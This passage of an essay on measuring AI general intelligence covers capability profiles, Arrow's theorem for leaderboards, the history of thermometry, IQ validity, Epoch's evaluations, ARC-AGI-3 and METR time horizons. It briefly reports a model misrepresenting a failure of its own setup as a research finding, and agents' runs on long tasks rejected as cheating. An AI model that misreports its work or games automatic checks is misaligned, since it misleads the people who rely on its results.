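- Profile stability is the correlation, r, between a system's original profile and its profile after a delay, without its usual tools or with reworded questions. The correlations are averaged and converted to a score with (1 + r)/2.
- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later.
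- Error decay measures how far the system reduces its errors over several attempts, with a penalty for steps backwards.

Reynolds combines the three scores with a geometric mean. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, while the arithmetic mean would be about 0.67.

A system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect 1 for profile stability, so Reynolds also reports the change in the average score. A system whose new profile bore no relation to the old one would get 0.5, which sounds better than it is. The tests would still provide information that no average of one day's scores contains. But the paper illustrates them with invented numbers, so it doesn't show how real systems would do.

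### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg, proposes a framework with no overall total. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

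The protocol has three stages:

1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check them.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Evaluators calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

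Expressing scores as percentages of people puts all ten faculties on a common scale, but evaluators must still combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. They could average the results or use item response theory.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may outperform different people at reasoning than at memory. If the faculties were independent, a system just above every median would outperform only about 1 person in 1,000 on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

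Many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to help build the missing tests.

### Human categories for machines

The theory behind the AGI Score describes how people differ. In people, a poor memory for short lists is informative because it tends to accompany other weaknesses. A machine with a different design may not have this pattern, so its abilities may not divide naturally into the same ten groups. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

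Tools also make it hard to say where a system's own ability ends. Hendrycks and colleagues regard internet search and very long inputs as "capability contortions" when they make up for a system's poor memory. GPT-5 could reason in writing before it answered, which arguably also uses a strength to cover a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this would not show how much history a system remembers if it can search the internet. Reynolds suggests degrading a tool and then removing it. If the system loses fewer than 20 percentage points at each step, the tool probably extends a real ability.

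Whether machines have something like a general factor is partly an empirical question. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined AI agents' results on a large collection of benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between agents as one number can. This component captured 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. Some of the difference may be due to chance, which affects single tasks more than whole benchmarks. One number therefore captured much of the variation between these agents, but it missed about a third even in benchmark scores. The result also doesn't cover abilities that the benchmarks didn't test.

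### Generality instead of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. It separates three assumptions that people often make together: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. An engineer could build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing that it has "athletic intelligence" or that those three sports represent all the others. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators need only the first assumption.

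They first define generality as average performance over a task distribution, which is the same quantity that Majumdar calls G. But they also argue that an average isn't enough, because one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones. They therefore plot the share of tasks a system solves at each level of difficulty, h. If ψ(h) is that share and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, the spread S is given by

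S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Generality is then 1/S. The following systems face tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 20:

| System | Average success | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder | 50% | 0.11 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 0.05 |
| Solves everything | 100% | 0.04 |

Of the two systems with equal averages, the measure gives a higher value to the one that is reliable up to a clear limit. But it gives the lowest value to the system that solves everything, because that system's successes cover the widest range of difficulty. The measure makes sense only for comparing systems with the same average, so evaluators have to report the average alongside it. They then have a profile again, and would need another rule to combine the two numbers.

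Dropping the word "intelligence" does avoid disputes about whether machines have some hidden property, but evaluators still have to choose the tasks.

### Arrow's theorem and leaderboards

All these averages are meaningful only if scores for different abilities are on comparable scales. A leaderboard can avoid this requirement by using only how the systems rank on each task. Each task then works like a ballot ranking the candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

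Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, prove a version for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
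- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Their example has nine tasks and three models, A, B and C. A fourth model, D, joins later.

| Number of tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A common rule counts how often each model beats another on a task. Suppose that across nine tasks, models A and B each have 10 wins and C has 7. Adding a fourth model, D, raises A to 16 wins and B to 19, so B takes the lead even though the results between A and B haven't changed. Majority voting, which ranks one model above another if it wins on more tasks, avoids this problem but can fail to produce a consistent overall order. In this example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five.

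The theorem doesn't apply to leaderboards that average scores, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But their rankings depend on the scale of each task's scores. Suppose one model scores 90 and 60 on two tasks while another scores 70 and 75, so the first leads by 75 to 72.5. If the first task consists of yes-or-no questions and someone replaces half of its answer key with coin tosses, the scores on it will fall to about 70 and 60. The models' order on each task hasn't changed, but the second model now leads by about 67.5 to 65.

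Zhang and Hardt tested 18 benchmarks, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed about the models, the more its overall ranking could shift after irrelevant changes like these. This is a problem for a test of general intelligence, which needs varied tasks.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight rules for combining rankings, so users can choose one that suits their preferences. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which compares algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, notes that benchmark designers usually aim for a single complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem.

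More hopefully, real rankings may not include the combinations that cause trouble. For example, majority voting is consistent if the number of voters is odd and we can line up the models so that each voter has a favourite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this and similar patterns in results from 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, with measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as the voters.

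Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The result depended on how different the measures were. With three measures of accuracy, the order was always consistent, but with one of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in only 80.84% of cases. A search also found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Under Arrow's theorem, no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but majority voting may still work for a particular set of models.

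### Decisions from a profile

When models can't be ranked consistently, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the model that beats every other or, if there isn't one, publishing a shortlist and leaving the final choice to users. The same reasoning supports publishing ability profiles without a total. Nobody needs to combine the scores if one system scores highest on every ability, and otherwise each reader can give more weight to the abilities they need.

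This works until someone has to make one decision for everybody. A regulator who wants stricter rules for AGI must decide whether a system qualifies, and a company that can buy only one system must choose between Hazel and Maple. The regulator could set a minimum for every ability, such as the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. That avoids averaging, but it means no strength can make up for a shortfall, so Hazel would fail a minimum of 50 however good its mathematics became.

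The company's choice also implies a view about how much each ability matters. If the company compares weighted averages and gives memory a weight of w, Hazel scores 90 − 80w and Maple scores 60, so choosing Hazel makes sense only if memory has less than 37.5% of the weight.

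## When an imperfect measure is good enough

The regulator and the company have to decide using scores that contain errors. Doctors, engineers and schools do the same every day. A measure can even become accurate before anyone knows exactly what it measures, as the thermometer did.

### How thermometers improved

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, wrote a book about temperature after noticing a circularity in how thermometers are tested. As he explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an evenly marked mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, we would have to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. We could instead predict the expansion from a theory of heat, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to develop that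 theory.

People originally judged temperature by touch. Then they made thermoscopes, unnumbered glass tubes in which a liquid rises as it gets warmer. They accepted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with touch, but soon found that they were more consistent than touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading, so people began using it to correct their sensations. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Investigators start with a standard they know is imperfect and use what they learn from it to improve it.

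Adding numbers revealed new disagreements. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, reproduces these readings from thermometers filled with different liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three put these five temperatures in the same order but with different gaps between them. Near freezing, a water thermometer gets even the order wrong, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C.

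In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for a thermometer by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. However, his calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, which John Dalton and others disputed.

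Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tested thermometers using almost no theory. He required thermometers of the same type to agree, since nothing can have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury read 354 in ordinary glass and 360.5 in crystal. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, so Regnault adopted them.

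People had been improving thermometers for two centuries by 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute temperature scale based on the theory of heat engines.

### Whether intelligence could follow the same path

Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, argue from this history that scientists can do good work with relatively bad measurements, and that the success of their explanations can help justify those measurements. They recommend that psychologists study what causes a test result and check whether different methods agree. AI evaluators can do this too. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used a strong model's failures to find faults in the test.

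But Regnault could assume that each thermometer measured the same quantity. If two intelligence tests disagree about Hazel and Maple, evaluators can't tell from the disagreement alone whether one test is faulty or the tests measure different abilities.

A single quantity may never capture some concepts. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* describes an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that poverty and the quality of a PhD programme have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing meaning. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* likewise argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not of quality of life.

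Michell (1997) makes a more basic objection in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*. He argues that anyone who claims to measure an attribute first has to show that it is quantitative, and that psychologists avoided this task by adopting a looser definition of measurement. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that item response theory does test whether an attribute is quantitative, though indirectly, because its models can fail to fit people's answers.

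Michell's objection matters most for claims about the size of differences. Evaluators who only want to rank systems have less to prove, but they still need a single quantity to rank them by. Repeatedly correcting a measure therefore looks more promising for a narrow capability, such as translating contracts, than for intelligence as a whole. Two tests that sample the same range of contracts should agree, so a disagreement points to a fault in at least one of them.

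Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is accurate, because they can share a bias. Regnault found that air thermometers agreed well with one another, but when his read 320.7, a thermometer filled with a different gas read 317.7. Chang also warns that iteration can reach a dead end, as it did when alchemists tried to make gold.

### What human intelligence tests predict

Intelligence tests became useful without a settled definition of intelligence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first one to predict how children would do at school, so that each child could go to a suitable one. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *What genome-wide association studies reveal about the association between intelligence and physical health, illness, and mortality* reports that a general factor captures about 40% or more of the variation in scores.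 Scores also predict people's education, occupations and lifespans.

The strength of the prediction varies. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher test score also has the better outcome. This conversion assumes that scores and outcomes are normally distributed.

| Outcome | Correlation with test scores | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
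|---|---|---|
| Standardised school tests | 0.61 to 0.77 | 71% to 78% |
| School grades | 0.44 | 65% |
| Job performance | 0.16 | 55% |

The first row comes from *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status and Academic Achievement?*, and the second from a meta-analysis cited in *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades*. Grades may be harder to predict because they also reflect months of self-control and motivation.

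The figure for jobs comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which combined 153 samples of 40,740 people from this century. Correcting for statistical problems, such as unreliable ratings of performance, raised the correlation to 0.22. An influential 1998 estimate was 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis of last century's data lowered that to 0.31. Critics think the new estimates are too low. If employers have already turned away most low scorers, the remaining workers differ less in ability, which hides part of the relationship. Supervisors' ratings may also be a poor measure of how well people work.

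Even a correlation of 0.22 between test scores and job performance can be useful to a large employer. If it hires the top 10% of applicants by test score, the average hire should perform better than about 65% of all applicants. But the test is a poor basis for choosing between two applicants, since the higher scorer will perform worse about 43% of the time.

Other critics object to using a single number. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call it a poor proxy for the variety of human competence and note that early tests favoured certain kinds of knowledge. They prefer Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which include musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. Dhar and colleagues add that IQ tests don't show how well people perform in some important cognitive abilities. The general factor is evidence that mental abilities aren't wholly separate, but if it captures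 about 40% of the variation, a single score leaves out more than half.

### Validity for a purpose

A mathematics test might place students in the right class but be useless for judging their teachers, so it makes little sense to call the test itself valid or invalid. In a widely used account of validity, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the meaning people give to a score and the action they take because of it have to be valid.

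*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the traditional kinds of evidence to AI:

- Content: the tasks cover the whole construct, including the parts that are hard to test.
- Criterion: scores correlate with an outcome outside the test, such as how well a system works once a company deploys it.
- Convergent and discriminant: scores correlate with measures of related things and don't correlate with measures of unrelated ones.

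Messick describes two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a reasoning test with only visual puzzles does. Or scores can depend on something irrelevant. A science exam with long, difficult passages is unfairly hard for poor readers, and a reading exam is unfairly easy for a student who already knows the passage. Similarly, an AI benchmark is unfairly hard for a model held back by an unsuitable scaffold and unfairly easy for one whose training data included the answers.

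Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on how the scores will be used. Difficult reading passages make a science exam a worse measure of how much science a student understands, but they may improve it for an employer choosing technicians who will have to read long manuals.

Borsboom rejects this emphasis on use. In his view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. If Gopnik is right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, no test of it can be valid by Borsboom's definition, however well the scores predict other things. A company could still use the scores to predict which system will answer its customers' emails best, if it had evidence for that prediction.

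This suggests giving up the broad claim and testing systems for particular uses. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that many people care about AGI mainly because it could replace workers in specific jobs, so evaluators should measure that directly and make weaker claims about general ability. The human evidence supports this only modestly. According to HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, the 2022 reanalysis found that job knowledge tests correlated with performance at 0.40, but samples of the work itself correlated at 0.33, barely higher than the 0.31 for general ability. Machines have more uneven abilities than people, so direct tests may have a larger advantage for them.

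Direct testing also takes more work as the number of uses grows. A company with one job to fill can test for that job, but the developer of a general-purpose system can't test everything its customers might try. A regulator deciding whether the system is AGI needs evidence for the broad claim that *Benchmarks as Microscopes* argues evaluators should avoid.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state what decision a score is meant to inform and which systems and test conditions it applies to.

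### How much accuracy a decision needs

Suppose that a system qualifies for some use if its true capability is at least 50, and that the test's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5. If the pass mark is also 50, the chance of a wrong verdict depends on how far the system is from the threshold:

| True capability | Chance that the system wrongly fails |
|---|---|
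| 70 | 0.003% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 52 | 34% |

The test is the same in every row. It is almost perfect for a system at 70, so money spent on improving it would be wasted, but it is not much better than a coin toss for a system at 52.

An evaluator can improve the verdict by averaging several tests with independent errors. Averaging four tests halves the standard deviation to 2.5, which lowers the chance of wrongly failing the system at 52 from 34% to 21%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 17 tests. A system at 50.2, ten times closer to the threshold, would need about 1,700.

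Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the tests share. If every test reads 3 points too low, a system with a true score of 52 will average 49, and more tests will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

The pass mark can also reflect which mistake would be worse. If approving a weak system is dangerous, a regulator could require a score of 60. A system with a true capability of 49 would then pass only 1.4% of the time, compared with 42% before. But a system at 55, which should pass, would now fail 84% of the time. The regulator can choose between these errors without making the test more accurate, but someone loses out when good systems are rejected.

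A crude test is enough if few systems are near the threshold or if misjudging those systems does little harm. But if AI developers release each system as soon as it seems to qualify, many may be near the threshold when evaluators have to judge them.

### Whether benchmarks predict anything else

Like human test scores, benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. In the Harbor-Index study, one number captured 67.1% of the variation in agents' benchmark scores, compared with about 40% for people's test scores. This doesn't show that machines have a stronger general factor, because newer systems tend to be better at almost everything, so including both older and newer systems can also raise the share.

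For example, suppose that two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year. Each has a standard deviation of 5 points within a year, and both average 40 in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of models from all three years, the correlation between the two abilities is about 0.73. But a company choosing among this year's models would learn nothing about one ability from a test of the other.

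A high correlation across many generations of AI is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can help anyone choose between current models. A fairer check is whether the benchmark predicts results on new tasks among the models a buyer might choose.

Hardy and colleagues' reliability figures give some idea of how well scores carry over to new tasks, though only to other benchmark tasks, because reliability is roughly the expected correlation between two separate tests built in the same way. By the calculation used for people, their projections imply that a model that beats another on one such test would beat it again on the second about 65% of the time if all the tasks come from one benchmark, and about 77% of the time if they come from nine.

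There is less evidence about results outside benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% covered how systems worked for people, and only 15% covered both. Researchers can't tell whether one kind of result predicts the other unless they have both for the same system.

### Scores without units

Even a benchmark that ranks systems well may be a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a higher number means a harder mineral, but the difference in hardness between 8 and 9 needn't equal the difference between 9 and 10. Most AI benchmarks likewise give only an order, at best. People nevertheless plot the scores over time and draw conclusions from the slope, a mistake sometimes called the y-axis problem.

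Suppose a new model solves 50% of a set of 300 mathematics problems, and its predecessor solved 30%. The new model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves the 60 additional problems because they are similar. The gain would also have been smaller if the designers had included fewer problems of that difficulty. And a score of 50% doesn't mean that the model is halfway to automating mathematics.

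Combining many benchmarks may not solve this, because they often have similar flaws. Twenty benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth only about three independent ones, by the formula for related questions.

Several remedies are possible:

- Use units that mean something outside the test, such as the money an agent earns, the time it saves people, or the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.
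- Use activities with built-in units. In chess, a gap of 200 points in Elo rating means that the stronger player should score about 76% of the available points, wherever on the scale the two players are.
- Sample tasks systematically from a definite domain, such as office work, and check the scores against real results.
- Otherwise, use scores only for rough rankings and for milestones, and compare examples of the systems' work side by side to judge how much they have improved.

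A system that can complete eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as intelligent as one that can complete only four-hour tasks. But knowing how long a task a system can complete is directly useful to a manager in a way that a rise in its benchmark score from 30% to 50% is not.

Many decisions can be made without units, since rankings and pass marks don't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. The lack of units is a problem for claims that progress is speeding up, or that AI is 80% of the way to some goal.

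### Rare disasters and unfamiliar systems

An accurate average can still lead to a bad decision if some failures are much worse than others. Suppose one system completes 95% of its tasks and its failures are harmless. Another completes 99%, but once in 10,000 tasks it deletes a customer's database, which costs $1 million. If each completed task is worth $10, then over 10,000 tasks the first system earns $95,000 and the second loses about $901,000.

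A test that measured both success rates exactly would favour the second system. A test of 1,000 tasks would also have about a 90% chance of missing the deletion. For this decision, evaluators need to search separately for severe failures.

A measure can also stop working when evaluators apply it to a new kind of system. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would score zero, partly because it can't read, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence. For Messick, only evidence can show whether a score means the same thing in a different group.

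With AI, we can make the opposite mistake and assume an ability that is missing. A person who got full marks in reading, writing and mathematics could almost certainly remember an address from earlier in the day, so an examiner testing people doesn't need to check. But GPT-5 got full marks for those abilities on the AGI Score and zero for storing long-term memories.

The same risk applies to systems that resemble earlier ones but are much more capable. Regnault's mercury thermometers all read 100 in boiling water, and at 150 degrees they still agreed to within about 0.6. At 350 they differed by as much as 6.5 degrees, which more careful testing in boiling water could not have revealed. If evaluators have compared a benchmark with real work only for this year's models, they will have to repeat the comparison when a developer builds a much stronger one.

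## How evaluators work with imperfect measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models by combining their benchmark scores into an index and by giving them some of its own staff's work. In November 2026 the two methods produced different results for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### A benchmark index and real work

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale of "general capability", as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. The calculation resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so Epoch can compare models that weren't all run on the same benchmarks.

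Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Epoch had just started publishing the probability that one model is more capable than another. Two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had both scored 169 in October, but Epoch put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable at 72%. This is more informative than calling them equal or ranking one first. But the 72% accounts only for uncertainty within the index, and it would be misleading if the benchmarks measured the wrong things.

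In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round of these tests, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

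Epoch's staff then graded the results by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the October leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%, and stresses that this is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Someone who relied on that report would have been misled, however many other requirements it met.

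Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of a rubric's requirements doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the task, since models may have met the easier requirements first. An employer who wants to hand over a task completely needs to know whether the work passes, which the average score doesn't show.

Eleven tasks are too few to measure an average precisely. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points. A lead as large as Fable 5.2's would then barely stand out from chance. Tasks in the same area are probably related, which would make the margin larger. Staff at a single organisation also chose the tasks and graded the results.

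Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for finding out what models still can't do, but it lowers their average scores. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, readers can infer little about what share of the organisation's work AI can do from a finding that no model meets the standard on any remaining task.

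A third evaluation ranked the same two models differently again. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in the fields where it expects the best models to matter most. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering.

| Evaluation | What the tasks cover | GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 |
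|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many existing benchmarks | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work | Tasks that Epoch's staff do | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | Eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology | GPT-6.2 Astra first |

All three results can be correct, because they are averages over different tasks. Epoch found the same kind of split within its index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an initial overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

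### Games without instructions

Another way to test general ability is to set tasks that no system could have practised, as the ARC-AGI series tries to do. Scores on the original puzzles counted only correct grids, but scores on ARC-AGI-3, the current version, depend on how efficiently a system learns to play small games.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first has people play each game without having seen it before. Their results set a baseline number of actions, h, for each level. If a system takes a actions to finish a level, and a is larger than h, its score for the level is

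(h/a)²

A system that matches the baseline number of actions gets full marks. One that needs twice as many gets 25%, one that needs ten times as many gets 1%, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Later levels count for more within each game, and the final score is the average across all the games.

The same total score can have very different causes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software. A system could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the marks and failing the rest. The first system would be a slightly inefficient learner, while the second would be unable to learn many of the games. Results for each level would distinguish the two. José Hernández-Orallo complained to Science News that developers often publish one accuracy figure without showing which questions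 a model got right.

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning. The AI software company MindStudio argues that this may be a fair test of a product that normally works that way, but objects to OpenAI's launch chart comparing the score with older models' results under less favourable conditions. Some of the apparent progress between models may come from the change in software.

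The formula also counts only the actions a system takes in the game, not the computation it uses to choose them, so two systems with equal scores may differ greatly in cost. On the original puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News.

A score of 99.9% puts a lower bound on Astra's ability. With that software, Astra can learn these games about as efficiently as the people who set the baseline. But the test can no longer measure how much better a later model is, because Astra's score is already almost the maximum. MindStudio reports that ARC Prize called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove general intelligence.

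Epoch's results support that caution, because the model that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 also mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. This may be because a game shows when a level is over, while a system doing research has to detect for itself that an experiment has failed.

### The length of tasks

METR reports its results in hours instead of percentages. Its measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself may finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

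1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for the agent by trying it on a small, separate set of tasks.
3. The agent attempts each of the main tasks six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
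4. Software marks the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%.

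An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on tasks slightly shorter than that horizon. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of completing tasks of about two hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones. Those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

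The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks and software, most results stayed within the old margins of error. A mistake in the analysis made more difference to one leading model, Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR first gave the model a horizon of about 14.5 hours and now lists it at about 12.0, after correcting the error in March, although the model's answers hadn't changed.

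Metavert also gives METR's estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, or between fivefold and elevenfold across the interval.

At that rate, models soon exceed what the tasks can measure. METR warns that its current set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the trend continued from Opus 4.6, a leading model nine months later would have a horizon of about 50 hours, which is hard to measure with much shorter tasks. Suppose β is still 0.6 and the longest tasks in a test take eight hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 65% of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon would solve about 86%. With only ten such tasks, two extra successes could quadruple the estimated horizon.

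The six attempts per task help less than they might seem to, because repeating a task that an agent always solves provides little new information about other tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

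Cheating is also more of a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours. An evaluator who trusted the automatic marks would have overestimated the horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Evaluators can add longer tasks, but then they have to pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

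The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR writes them so that a newcomer can complete them from the instructions alone and software can score the results. A professional usually knows the project already and may have to satisfy other people whose wishes are unclear. METR therefore compares the people in its tests to new employees or freelancers, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

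Code can pass every test and still need work before a project will accept it. To test the effect of automatic marking, METR (2025) scored agents' work on open-source software tasks both with the original programmers' tests and by manual review. Performance was substantially lower under manual review. METR suggested that this could help explain why AI tools slowed down experienced developers in its trial, even though many of their tasks took about an hour and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour.

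Time horizons also have the y-axis problem, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) finds in every available measure of AI. The doubling time therefore describes how fast AI is progressing on METR's tasks, not how fast its intelligence is growing.

### Deciding that a model is below a danger level

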